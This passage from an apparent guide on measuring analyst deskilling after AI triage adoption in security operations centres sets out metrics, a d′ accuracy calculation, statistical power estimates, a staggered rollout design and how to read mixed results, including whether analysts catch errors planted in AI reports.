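| Share of planted AI errors caught | Wrong or incomplete AI reports, from the first weeks of use | Fakes that are easy to recognise |
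| Burnout | A validated, anonymous questionnaire such as the Maslach Burnout Inventory | A major incident just before one of the surveys |
| Hours on each kind of work | A sampled week of searching, judging, writing, hunting and training | Estimates from memory |
| Juniors' progress | The unassisted test at fixed points after they join | Recruits who arrive better prepared than earlier ones |

The Cloud Security Alliance also suggests tracking how many of the expected steps analysts complete and how much detail they write. These warning signs are easy to track, but once an agent runs the searches and drafts the report, they mostly reflect the agent's work.

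Accuracy needs two numbers, since an analyst who escalates everything catches every attack. Gan and Gan recommend a standard measure called d′ (d-prime), which combines them:

d′ = z(share of attacks caught) − z(share of harmless alerts flagged)

Here z converts a percentage into its position on a normal curve. Suppose analysts catch 80% of attacks and flag 10% of harmless alerts before adoption, which gives a d′ of 2.12. A year later they catch 90% of attacks but flag 25% of harmless alerts, which gives a d′ of 1.96. They catch more attacks only because they have become more suspicious, and their ability to tell attacks from harmless alerts appears slightly worse.

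That difference could easily be chance. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 error cases and 100 clean ones measures d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. The difference between two such tests has a standard error of about 0.35, so only a change of about 0.7 or more could be clearly distinguished from chance. At 12 minutes a case, 200 cases take 40 hours. Ten analysts could do 20 each in half a day, which is enough for a usable team average but too few cases to measure any one person well. A small SOC can therefore detect a large loss, but it will need repeated tests or partners to detect a moderate one.

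A fall in test scores after adoption might also have another cause, such as staff turnover. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines deskilling as making worse unaided decisions after repeated AI use than the same people would have made had they never used it. A SOC can approximate that comparison by giving its teams the AI in random order, a few months apart, and testing everyone each time. The teams still waiting show roughly how the others would have scored without it.

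### Reading the results

| Measure | Relief without skill loss | Satisfaction hiding skill loss |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | Rises | Rises |
| Accuracy with the AI on | Rises | Rises |
| Burnout score | Falls | Falls or stays the same |
| Hours | Move from searching to hunting and harder cases | Move to more tickets or to lighter checking |
| Unassisted accuracy | Holds steady | Falls |
| Planted AI errors caught | Holds steady or rises | Falls |
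| Juniors' progress | Matches that of earlier recruits | Slows |

Managers usually see measures like those in the first two rows, which are the same in both cases. Satisfaction is especially uninformative, since Zorz reports that staff were satisfied even when they thought AI was holding back their skills.

Mixed results can show what to change. If analysts do worse without the AI but still catch the errors planted in its reports, they have probably lost practice at searching, and it would be sensible to give them more manual cases. If they do well without it but miss the planted errors, they have the skill and aren't using it, so the SOC should try having them record a verdict before they see the AI's, or giving them fewer reports per shift. If skill holds steady but burnout doesn't fall, the SOC can check the hours record to see whether new tickets have filled the time saved. If they haven't,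 the cause is more likely to be something triage software can't change, such as poor management or a lack of recognition.
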